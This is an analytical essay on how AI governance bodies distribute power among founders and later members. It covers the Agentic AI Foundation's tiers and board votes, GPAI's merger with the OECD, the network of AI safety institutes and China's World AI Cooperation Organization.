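SAFA's founders have not yet published a charter. Technology companies that want to share software or a technical standard rarely write their own. They usually use a host organisation, most often the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that began with the Linux operating system and now supports hundreds of projects. The host provides a legal home, staff and a standard charter. Membership fees vary, and companies that pay the highest fee normally get a seat on a governing board.

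This form of charter separates funding from technical work. Under the charter of LF Edge (2021), a Linux Foundation group for software that processes data close to its source, a governing board guides a common fund, while each software project has its own charter. Buying a board seat does not give a company the right to approve code changes. This gives the engineers some protection, though a board can still influence their work by choosing which projects to adopt and fund.

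### Eight founding seats

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation for software used by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with digital tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it by agreement, and each contributed a project, according to the launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI models to connect to tools and data. Block gave goose, a program that runs agents. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a convention for writing instructions to coding agents in a text file. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined the three co-founders in the top membership tier, Platinum.

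The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its prices and the rights that come with them. These are the dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Members, August 2026 | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8, the maximum | 8, one each |
| Gold | $200,000 | About 43 | 1, shared and elected |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | About 160 | None |
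| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | More than 30 | None |

The lower three counts are estimates that do not account for members that left or changed tier. They add the newcomers in three later announcements to the 18 Gold and 23 Silver members at the launch. The announcements came from the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) in February and from the Linux Foundation in May (*Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*) and August (*Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

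At these prices the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million altogether, and the Gold members pay about $8.6 million. Gold members thus contribute about three-quarters of the two tiers' dues but get only one of their nine board seats. The date of joining matters more here than the price, although people often describe such consortia as selling influence. Alibaba, JPMorgan Chase and Visa could easily afford another $150,000 for Platinum membership, but it was already full when they joined and is still listed as unavailable.

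It is reasonable to keep a board small, since fifty directors would find it hard to agree, but a small board doesn't have to reserve nearly every seat for the companies that joined first. The charter of FINOS (2024), the Linux Foundation's group for financial software, allows for more than one Gold representative and adds a Silver representative and the chair of the technical committee.

### Who can block what

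The Agentic AI Foundation's full board has nine directors. In July 2026 its *Governing Board* page listed eight. Seven came from Platinum members, and the eighth, from Shopify, represented all Gold members. Block had no director on the list, although one of its engineers sat on the Technical Committee.

Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that the board handles strategy, budget and membership policy, while the committee reviews and approves projects. The board appointed the committee and chose one person from each Platinum member, as its chair David Nalley explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). The same eight companies therefore dominate both bodies, despite what looks like the usual separation of money from technical work.

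| Group | Board seats (of 9) | Technical Committee seats (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Block and OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| The other five Platinum members | 5 | 5 |
| Gold members | 1 | 0 |
| Silver and Associate members | 0 | 0 |
| People elected by the projects' contributors | 0 | 0 |

If the board decides by simple majority, the three co-founders cannot pass anything by themselves, and they need two more votes to block a proposal. The other five Platinum members could outvote them even if the Gold director sided with the co-founders. The companies that contributed the technology therefore did not keep control of the board together, and power is spread quite evenly among the eight Platinum members.

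The Gold director has as much formal power as any other director. If the other eight vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, they split four to four 27% of the time, and the Gold director decides. But about 43 companies share the Gold seat, including banks, chip users and software firms that may want different things. Five Platinum directors who agree can also pass a decision without the Gold vote.

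Blocking a new project is easier. A project needs the support of more than half of all the committee's members and then the board's approval, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants. Four of the eight members can therefore block a project, even by not voting, so the co-founders would need only one ally. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made progress.

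Some comparable bodies guarantee seats to people involved in the technical work. The PQCA's *TAC Charter* allows projects to gain voting representation on the technical committee of an alliance for quantum-resistant cryptography. The foundation behind Matrix, an open messaging protocol, reserves two board seats for the team that maintains its specification, under its *Governing Board Terms of Reference* (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation has no such seat. Nick Cooper is one of MCP's core maintainers, who review and decide on changes to the protocol, but he sits on the board as OpenAI's representative.

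Platinum members also hold the offices. A director from Amazon chairs the board and one from Google is treasurer, while people from Anthropic and Microsoft lead the Technical Committee. The election rules of the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), another Linux Foundation group, restrict the posts of chair and treasurer to its top tier of members. The Agentic AI Foundation's staff have some influence too. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, used to run open source at Block and now helps shape which projects join, according to the foundation's *Staff* page.

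Founders could easily protect these privileges under the usual amendment rule. The Linux Foundation's *Financial Services Open Source AI Fund* agreement and its *The OpenSearch Software Foundation Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* both allow a fund's governing board to amend the charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. Linux Foundation charters commonly require two-thirds of the whole board for an amendment, which would be six votes out of nine. Any four Platinum companies could then block a change, and the Gold and Silver members could not pass one even if they all voted together. The Linux Foundation could refuse an amendment that hurt smaller members, but large technology companies fund much of its work and hold many seats on its own board.

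This is a poor bargain for later members by the test drawn from Ikenberry's theory, because they cannot remove the founders' privileges. But members of the Agentic AI Foundation risk less than members of a body that could halt the release of a model. Even a company that never joins can use MCP without paying.

### Influence without a seat

A small company has a better chance of shaping a standard than of shaping the budget. It can propose a project without being a member, but an accepted project brings neither membership nor a board seat. Solo.io, a networking company and Silver member, built agentgateway, which manages traffic between agents and tools and is now one of the Foundation's projects.

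MCP Apps, an extension to MCP released in January 2026, is an even better example. It lets tools display forms and dashboards inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing partly on a community project called MCP-UI. The developers of MCP-UI had working code that the large companies wanted, which gave them influence that no membership tier provides. Working code could hardly give them the same influence over how the Foundation spends its money.

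Companies below Platinum can also join working groups, which write proposals on subjects such as security and agents' identities. In February 2026 Platinum and Gold members chaired these groups. By October Silver members could chair them too, and Associates could propose new ones. These are useful ways to take part, but the board and the Technical Committee still decide what to do with the proposals. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), a post on the Foundation's site, admits that for many members the route to contributing had "stayed foggy".

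Founders also have informal influence. When Anthropic donated MCP, the protocol's rules let its lead maintainers, who had created it at Anthropic, veto other maintainers' decisions. A company with one of nine board seats could therefore employ the people with the final say over the protocol. Board seat counts don't reflect this influence, which may have been good for MCP because its creators knew it best.

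Non-profits have less formal power in the Agentic AI Foundation than in the Partnership on AI, where they hold half the board. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Stanford University and the physics laboratory CERN joined as Associates, so they pay nothing and have no vote. They can still contribute to the technical work if they have engineers with time to spare, but campaign groups seldom have them.

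### The AI Alliance and MLCommons

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, with more than fifty companies, universities and research institutes, to promote open development of AI. It consists of two linked non-profits. One is a charity for research, shared software and education, and the other is a trade association that can lobby and set commercial standards. Each has a board that controls finance and legal matters. The AI Alliance's governance summary includes no rule for who fills either board's seats, so outsiders cannot count the votes as they can for the Agentic AI Foundation.

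The Alliance gives the people who run its projects a lot of freedom. Project leaders make the daily decisions on projects that belong to the Alliance, while other projects stay under the control of a member company, with or without the Alliance's help. Anyone may contribute to a project, even if their employer is not a member, so people who don't pay can help decide how a dataset or a piece of software works. But the boards or their delegates decide which projects the Alliance adopts or supports, and membership is for organisations that commit to sponsoring a major part of the program.

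A charter can accommodate a founder without giving it a larger vote, as the Alliance's licence rules show. The Alliance normally requires permissive licences, which let people use and change the work almost freely. It exempts general-purpose models that members control, because many developers attach conditions on responsible use. Meta's Llama models need this exemption because their licences restrict some uses and require the very largest companies to ask Meta's permission. The exemption also suits many other developers, so it is only weak evidence that Meta got special treatment.

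MLCommons runs benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests that researchers from companies and universities began in 2018. When MLCommons launched in 2020, its founding board had representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor, Vijay Janapa Reddi. Intel and Nvidia sold chips that the tests compared, and Google designed its own chips. These companies had an interest in which tasks were chosen, because a chip that is fast at recognising images may be mediocre at generating text.

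Rivalry among the companies limits this problem. MLPerf submitters review one another's results before publication, so a small chipmaker can challenge a result from Nvidia, and Nvidia's other competitors will probably want to help. Users of AI systems have no such allies, which matters more for AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons released in 2024 to test how chatbots respond to dangerous or harmful requests. Developers compete to look safe, but they may all prefer a test that most of them can pass.

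### When copying a project is a real exit

Defenders of these consortia can reply that votes matter little when the code is open. If the founders abuse their position, anyone may *fork* the project, which means copying it, developing the copy separately and inviting others to follow. That possibility should restrain the founders even if nobody ever does it.

Copying a project's code to escape one company's control has worked several times. In March 2024 the company Redis put its popular database under a licence that restricted how cloud providers could sell it. Within about a week, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others were backing a copy called Valkey at the Linux Foundation, and some experienced Redis developers moved there. Redis offered an open-source licence again the following year. Similarly, in 2014, contributors to Node.js, a system for running programs on web servers, were unhappy with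 one company's control and started a copy called io.js. The two sides reunited in 2015 under a new foundation that gave contributors more say.

In both cases the people who left could maintain the software themselves. Their users did not have to wait for everyone else to switch, because a database works just as well when other companies run a different one. The same is true of goose, which any company with enough engineers could copy, change and use the next day.

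A protocol is different, because both ends of a connection have to follow it. When the Agentic AI Foundation launched, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to a tool or data source. Suppose some dissatisfied members made an incompatible copy of MCP and persuaded the owners of 500 servers to switch to it. An agent that used only the copy could reach about 5% of the servers. Its developer could support both versions, but would have to do more work and would still depend on MCP's maintainers for the other 95% or so.

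A compatible copy avoids that loss but gives its developers little independence. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers released the largest change since its launch, removing the sessions that many remote servers had relied on. Anyone with a compatible copy would eventually have had to make the same change. Large companies also face pressure to adopt a single standard. In August 2025 IBM merged its own protocol for communication between agents into Google's rival Agent2Agent, as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) recounts. A year later Agent2Agent moved into the Foundation, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports. The move left dissatisfied companies with one fewer independent alternative.

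Names and shared services make it harder for contributors to leave and start their own version of a project. An open licence usually covers the code but not the trademark. When contributors left Oracle's OpenOffice in 2010, they had to call their version LibreOffice, and many people kept downloading OpenOffice for years after most of its developers had left. The Agentic AI Foundation now offers an official MCP certification, which a breakaway version of MCP would lack. A group that left would also have to replace the infrastructure and publicity that the foundation provides for its projects.

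Benchmarks are the hardest to copy usefully. Anyone can run the MLPerf code, but they must label the results as unverified unless MLCommons has reviewed them. For AILuminate, MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. This is good testing practice, but it also prevents anyone who leaves from taking the official prompts with them.

Trademark ownership can also restrain founders. The Linux Foundation usually takes ownership of a project's name, so a company that donates a protocol can't later withdraw the name or license it only to companies it favors. This protects users more against Anthropic acting alone than against the eight Platinum members acting together.

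Those eight could also leave more easily than anyone else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud services where many customers build their agents. If all three adopted a copy of MCP, many of their customers would probably follow, whereas a Silver member with forty employees might be the only one using its copy. The threat of a fork therefore gives more power to companies that already have board seats, and a small member's best hope in a dispute is that one of those companies agrees with it.

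## The Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes

Governments also start bodies in small groups and admit others later. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is unrelated to the Partnership on AI, began in 2020 with governments that professed the same values. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, for government offices that test AI models, followed in 2024. Members of both are formally equal, so any inequality between them must come from something other than votes.

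### The price of American membership

In June 2018, shortly before a summit of the G7 group of large advanced economies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that Canada and France wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) dates the panel's mandate to December 2018. Under the mandate, which is on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the panel would produce analysis "in order to guide AI policy development".

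A year later the United States was the only G7 member that had not agreed. WIRED (2020) quotes Lynne Parker, then a White House technology official, who feared the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies whose AI principles the US had already endorsed.

The US joined GPAI in May 2020. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, wanted democracies to counter Chinese companies trying to shape facial recognition standards at the United Nations. He had also won a change in GPAI's role. In Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, he says American negotiators worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The US also pushed for the OECD to host GPAI and to base it on the OECD's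 principles, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

Brookings adds that American membership led to the new name, because the Trump administration disliked the old one's similarity to the climate panel's. But WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, before the US joined. If the founders changed the name to please Washington, they did so before getting anything in return.

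The other six G7 members could have gone ahead without the US, and India, New Zealand and the European Union were also interested. They even had some go-it-alone power, since American companies might have had to follow rules that the rest of the G7 developed. But the US had most of the leading AI companies, and a body without it would have had much less influence. The US could do well without GPAI, and the founders gave up a large part of their original purpose to get it to join. The concession was still in place in 2022, when GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) confined it to applying AI and existing principles "rather than" developing norms or policy.

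Fifteen founding members announced the partnership on 15 June 2020: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they committed themselves to AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". India and Singapore were the only founding countries outside the OECD.

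### Equal votes and two national centres

GPAI's highest body was a council of all its members, which met once a year at ministerial level and three times at working level. It voted only when somebody objected to a proposal. Most decisions then needed two-thirds of the votes, including decisions to admit or expel a member or change the terms of reference.

By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, so a decision needed 20 votes and any ten members could block it. The fifteen founders therefore needed votes from at least five of the fourteen later members to pass anything. Founders had no reserved seats on the council, and members chose a new incoming chair each year by simple majority. Judged by its voting rules, GPAI treated later members far better than the Agentic AI Foundation does.

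Experts from science, business, unions and civil society also had some formal power. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a steering committee of five government and six non-government representatives assessed each applicant country and made a recommendation to the council. The 2022 terms gave governments a sixth seat and moved the assessment to a meeting of governments, though the committee could still send its views. The committee's decisions needed eight of twelve votes, so neither the government nor the non-government members could act without some support from the other group.

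The experts did most of their work in groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The Canadian and French governments funded two centres, in Montreal and Paris, to support these groups. The centres' formal role was to provide "operational and administrative assistance", but Brookings argues that in practice two countries organised and oversaw all the substantive work, and that other members felt the founders were in control. The centres also ran the competition for self-nominated experts, and later the elections for the experts' seats on the steering committee. Japan eventually added a third centre in Tokyo.

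Funding problems made it hard for anyone else to catch up. Members were supposed to share the cost of the secretariat at the OECD equally, but contributions were voluntary. At the 2024 rate of €54,000 each, all 29 members together would have paid about €1.6 million a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Governments also found it nearly impossible to give money to a centre that belonged to another government. A member that wanted more influence over the work therefore had a full vote on the council but no easy way to pay for the staff who did it.

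One rule did give every member a veto over a centre's plans to accept significant outside money or help for a project. Members could use it to stop a company from buying its way into a project through Montreal or Paris, but not to make either centre take up a project they wanted.

GPAI's experts and governments also disagreed about what it was for. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the US and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to governments and that GPAI should supply practical tools. According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results, while the OECD's own network of experts produced a widely used definition of AI and a system for tracking AI incidents.

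### Who gained from the merger

The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the old agreement by six months. Their ministers also promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The following year's declaration, published by India's Press Information Bureau, refers to that pledge.

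That independence did not last long. A working group, initially of 18 members, offered a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a merger with the OECD's own work on AI. GPAI's members chose the merger in March 2024. Their working-level council approved the final plan, a concept note (GPAI, 2024), on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June, so a minister who objected would have risked leaving GPAI without a secretariat. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

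| | GPAI before the merger | GPAI since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Two-thirds of members if anyone objects | Consensus |
| Admitting a country | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Experts' formal role | Half of the steering committee's votes | Observers, without a vote |
| Reports under GPAI's name | Written and approved by experts | Drafted by OECD staff, approved by governments |
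| Yearly payment | €54,000 | €20,000, or nothing extra for OECD members |

GPAI's six members outside the OECD gained the most on paper. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore could now take part in the OECD's AI work with the same rights as its 38 members, for less than half what they had paid before. Sixteen OECD countries that had never joined GPAI also became members without having to apply.

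Under the plan, GPAI members are on an "equal footing" in every discussion and decision within GPAI. But GPAI's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members adopt. At the standard fee, the eight countries now in GPAI but outside the OECD pay a total of €160,000 a year, so nearly all the secretariat's money comes from OECD members. India, one of the eight, can block a line in GPAI's own budget, but it would have no vote if the OECD decided to spend less on AI.

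The OECD's staff also gained influence. They draft GPAI's reports, organise its meetings and coordinate its experts. The centres used to do at least part of each of these tasks. Every government must still consent to the staff's drafts, so their power lies mainly in choosing what goes into them.

The merger clearly reduced experts' power. Before it, a working group could publish a report on its own authority, with a disclaimer saying whose views it contained. A report under GPAI's name now needs consensus among governments, and any one of them can hold it up. Experts may still publish separately under an "affiliated" brand, after members have had three weeks to comment. They also help prepare proposals in a steering group that makes no decisions. GPAI used to be a partial exception to the argument in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) that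 states keep the decisive role even in AI bodies that appear to give companies and civil society equal standing.

The founders, France and Canada, lost control of the expert groups but kept more influence than most members have, even though members had justified the merger partly as a way to give everyone an equal part. Their centres and Japan's each have a seat on the steering group, where they can propose projects, and the plan included no new centres for the time being. Science|Business (2024) reports that the three governments continue to fund the centres and decide their roles.

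The change to consensus is harder to judge. It gives Senegal the same formal veto as the United States, which is more protection than one vote in 29, but as in the trade system, a small state may be unable to keep using it. Consensus also makes it harder for new countries to join, because a single member can now keep a country out, while the old rule required ten.

### What the values test keeps out

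To join GPAI, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries and the European Union. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger, and fellow ministers welcomed both in February 2026, according to the summary by GPAI (2026). The summary describes expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective.

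Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. The OECD's principles call for respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout an AI system's life, but a government can adhere to them without holding an election. Every existing member had to accept the Saudi application or at least not object. The values test therefore seems to depend more on whether a country commits to certain words about AI, and whether the members want it to join, than on how it is governed. Members may well be sensible to include a country that plans to use a great deal of AI, but relying on their judgment makes the test a weaker guarantee of cohesion than "shared democratic values" suggests.

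The requirement to nominate experts probably keeps out more countries. A government with few AI researchers may be unable to meet it, however strongly it supports human rights, though it is fair to ask members to contribute something. In 2024 an OECD official told Science|Business that Africa was a focus for new members. Senegal, which had joined before the merger, is still the only African member.

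### Ten institutes with unequal access

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US served as the first chair.

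Some members had joined before they had an institute. The mission statement allows for this by referring to "government mandated offices" as well. Kenya had not established an institute at the launch, and Australia announced its own only a year later. The funding that governments have announced also varies enormously:

| Member | Announced public funding |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million at the start in 2023, later about £66 million a year |
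| Canada | C$50 million over five years |
| United States | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million to set up its institute |

These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so the comparison is rough, but Britain was spending around ten times as much per year as Canada. Its institute also had more than a hundred technical staff. A small institute may be able to follow such a team's methods, but it could not repeat many of its tests.

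The American institute had far less money than the British one, yet in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, so funding does not explain who gets early access. Both companies are American, and the US government has much more power over them than Kenya's does. The British institute had less legal power over the companies, but its engineers' findings were useful to them. Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Membership of the network did not entitle the other eight members to do the same.

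The network's own joint exercises used models that did not require special access. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone with enough computing power could download. It largely checked whether different institutes would get similar results from the same test. Singapore then led an exercise in ten languages, again with downloadable models. These exercises spread skill well and help a new institute much more than a seat at a meeting would, but they do not provide access to unreleased models. That access matters most if the purpose is to find a danger before it reaches the public.

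Kenya's part in the language exercise shows what a member without a large laboratory can contribute. Kiswahili was among the ten languages tested, and a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language the developer hardly tested. Farsi and Telugu were also included, although neither is a main language of any member, so a language can be included without a member government to represent it. But a member government can keep asking for its language to be included.

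In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the launch. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year. Other members may have liked the change, but the network was probably following the two institutes with the best access.

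Britain still appears to be coordinator in 2026. The network has met in Seoul under its new name and published a document on good practice in testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces that document. In June, Guey and colleagues still classified the network as US-led, based on its 2024 founding documents. The role of coordinator suits Britain, which has the largest staff of any member, and probably gives it some control of the agenda, even though the title sounds weaker than chair.

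### Speed, secrets and states without a seat

Brookings argues that small groups of like-minded members can move quickly, avoid gridlock and prepare the way for wider agreements. The network is decent evidence for speed, since it launched six months after its statement of intent. GPAI doesn't support that claim, because it took two years to launch with fifteen members and another four to reach 29. The World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement got 29 signatories in a single day.

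Much of the difference between GPAI and the network probably comes from what governments had to settle to start each one. GPAI needed a mandate, a secretariat and money, and its members disagreed about all three despite their common values. The network started with a short statement about technical cooperation. A small club can evidently form quickly if it postpones the hardest questions, and a larger group could do the same.

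Secrecy is a better argument for a small membership, as it was for the Frontier Model Forum, because developers would stop sharing unreleased models if the test results leaked. But this argument would justify a group even smaller than the network. In 2024 the most sensitive joint tests involved only two governments, and the network's other eight members did not take part. Secrecy is also no reason to keep a country out of discussions about how to design tests, since institutes can publish their designs and often do.

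Neither GPAI nor the network of AI safety institutes can bind non-members, and GPAI's terms of reference created no legal obligations even for members. The charge that such clubs write rules for states without a seat is therefore about influence, which spreads when one text becomes the basis for another. G7 discussions in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD's AI principles of 2019, and the G20, a larger group of major economies, then based its own principles on them. The G7 later wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. GPAI is now trying to get more companies to report on how they follow the code, though most of its members had no part in writing it.

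Later supporters of these texts agreed to them, and many presumably thought they were good, but they had little chance to change them. The US got a different mandate for GPAI by delaying joining, whereas a small country that delays is usually offered the same text a year later. GPAI has begun to involve some outsiders earlier, by developing a set of policy tools with countries and organisations beyond its membership. These outsiders help draft the tools, but GPAI's members still decide by consensus what it publishes.

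Croatia's position shows how little choice an applicant may have. In January 2026 its government approved an application to join GPAI, which is one of the conditions for joining the OECD, according to tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI*. Croatia may want to be in GPAI anyway, and €20,000 is not much for a state to pay. But if it disliked GPAI's terms, refusing them could keep it out of the OECD, a far more important organisation. The merger thus gave GPAI some of the OECD's power over would-be members, which GPAI's fifteen founders never had on their own.

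## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has no values test like GPAI's, and 38 states have become founding members. China proposed the organization and was the first to ratify its treaty. But the treaty gives China no larger vote than it gives Lesotho, so any special influence China has must come from something other than its vote.

### From a speech to 38 founding members

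Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. China had not disclosed the charter's details, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

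The preparations took almost a year. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up the work and welcomed all parties (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). The founding text went to the governments China invited in the first round, but the public still could not read it two days after the signing, according to Hárs's *WAICO emerges* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which clauses, if any, the invited states changed.

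The first 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July at a ceremony attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University reports that Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more states a day later. By 9 November one more had signed, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson described all 38 as founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The later signatories therefore seem to have the same status as the first 29.

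### Who joined and who stayed out

The first 37 signatories appear by region in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia under Asia:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
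| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

None of the 37 countries belongs to the G7, the European Union or the OECD. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, or about 3.3 billion people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

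Hárs suggests that the US stayed out because its government opposes heavy regulation of AI, and the EU because it already has its own law. Hárs also suggests that India might have stayed away because Pakistan was joining and because Indian officials tend to look to European rules. Pakistan's participation can't be the whole explanation, because India and Pakistan both belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, another body in which China is a leading member. Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China over the South China Sea, but Vietnam signed despite its own long-running dispute with China over the same waters.

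Hárs also thinks that Ethiopia and Kenya had "little choice" because they owe China so much for infrastructure. If so, their consent would mean less than it appears to. Debt may well have mattered, but Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and is not on the list. About three-quarters of African states are also not on it, and many of them owe China money too. Most of them must have been able to refuse, apparently without serious consequences.

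Joining was also easy, and it did not require a government to choose sides. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and GPAI, and Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. A state in two such bodies has a better alternative to staying in either one, because it can take its experts and support to the other.

### One vote each

The signed agreement provides for a Council and a Secretariat, according to an article-by-article account by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The Council makes decisions, which the Secretariat carries out, and may set up subsidiary bodies. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, and its functions include helping members build AI skills, matching supply with demand among them, and coordinating their rules and technical standards.

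| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Joining | Open to any state, with the Council's approval |
| Observers | Non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, if the Council agrees |
| Chair of the Council | Elected at the yearly plenary, with regard to geographical balance |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Decisions | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |
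| Withdrawal | At least one year's written notice |

If all 38 founding members ratify, a decision needs 26 votes when every member votes, and any 13 members can block it. When only the quorum of 26 takes part, 18 votes are enough to pass a decision, fewer than half the membership, and nine members can block it. China therefore needs between eight and twelve allies to block a proposal that comes to a vote. It probably has them on most subjects, but it would need to seek their support.

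China can object alone while the Council is seeking consensus. The other members may then call a vote, but only after exhausting "every effort" to reach consensus, and someone has to decide when they have done so. According to Magliveras, the treaty leaves the chair's powers to later rules of procedure. Even if the procedure is fair, a government that depends on Chinese loans or training may not want to be the one to call a vote against China. Steinberg found the same weakness in the trade system's consensus rule.

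Open membership is conditional here too, because the Council must approve each applicant. The treaty sets no criteria for applicants, so thirteen members out of 38 could keep a state out without giving a reason. GPAI's test is stricter on paper, but an applicant at least knows what it has to show.

### Why China has more votes in a bank

China also proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and negotiated its articles with the other founders. Hárs sees the bank as part of a pattern in which China works through an existing organisation where it can gain enough influence and otherwise builds a parallel one. Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the IMF and the World Bank. Each member's votes in the new bank depend largely on how much capital it subscribes, and China is the largest shareholder.

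A shareholder can block a bank's major decisions without holding a majority of the votes. Suppose a bank has 100 votes and a major decision needs 75. A shareholder with 26 votes can block any such decision alone, because the others have only 74. If it had 25, the others would have exactly the 75 they need to pass the decision without it.

The Banzhaf index barely reflects this. If the other members have 20, 20, 20 and 14 votes, there are five winning coalitions, and the largest member belongs to all of them. It has 5 of the 17 swings, or 29%, only slightly more than its share of the votes. The index is low because the largest member also needs at least three of the other four to pass anything. But a member that is mostly content with the existing rules mainly needs to be able to block changes, and the largest member can do that alone.

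Such a veto can disappear as a bank grows. If new members bring four votes and the threshold stays at three-quarters, a major decision needs 78 of 104 votes, and the members other than the largest shareholder now have exactly 78. To keep its veto, the largest shareholder must buy more shares or keep newcomers' shares small. China has no veto in WAICO, so it can invite everyone without that risk.

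China may have accepted so much less voting power in WAICO because the organization has no capital and its decisions so far put little at risk. A bank, by contrast, lends its shareholders' money, so a shareholder that other members outvote can lose money directly. China also drafted WAICO's text, so it may have felt as secure with equal votes as the American planners of the International Trade Organization eventually did.

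### Who pays

The Council will set each member's yearly contribution, using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay.

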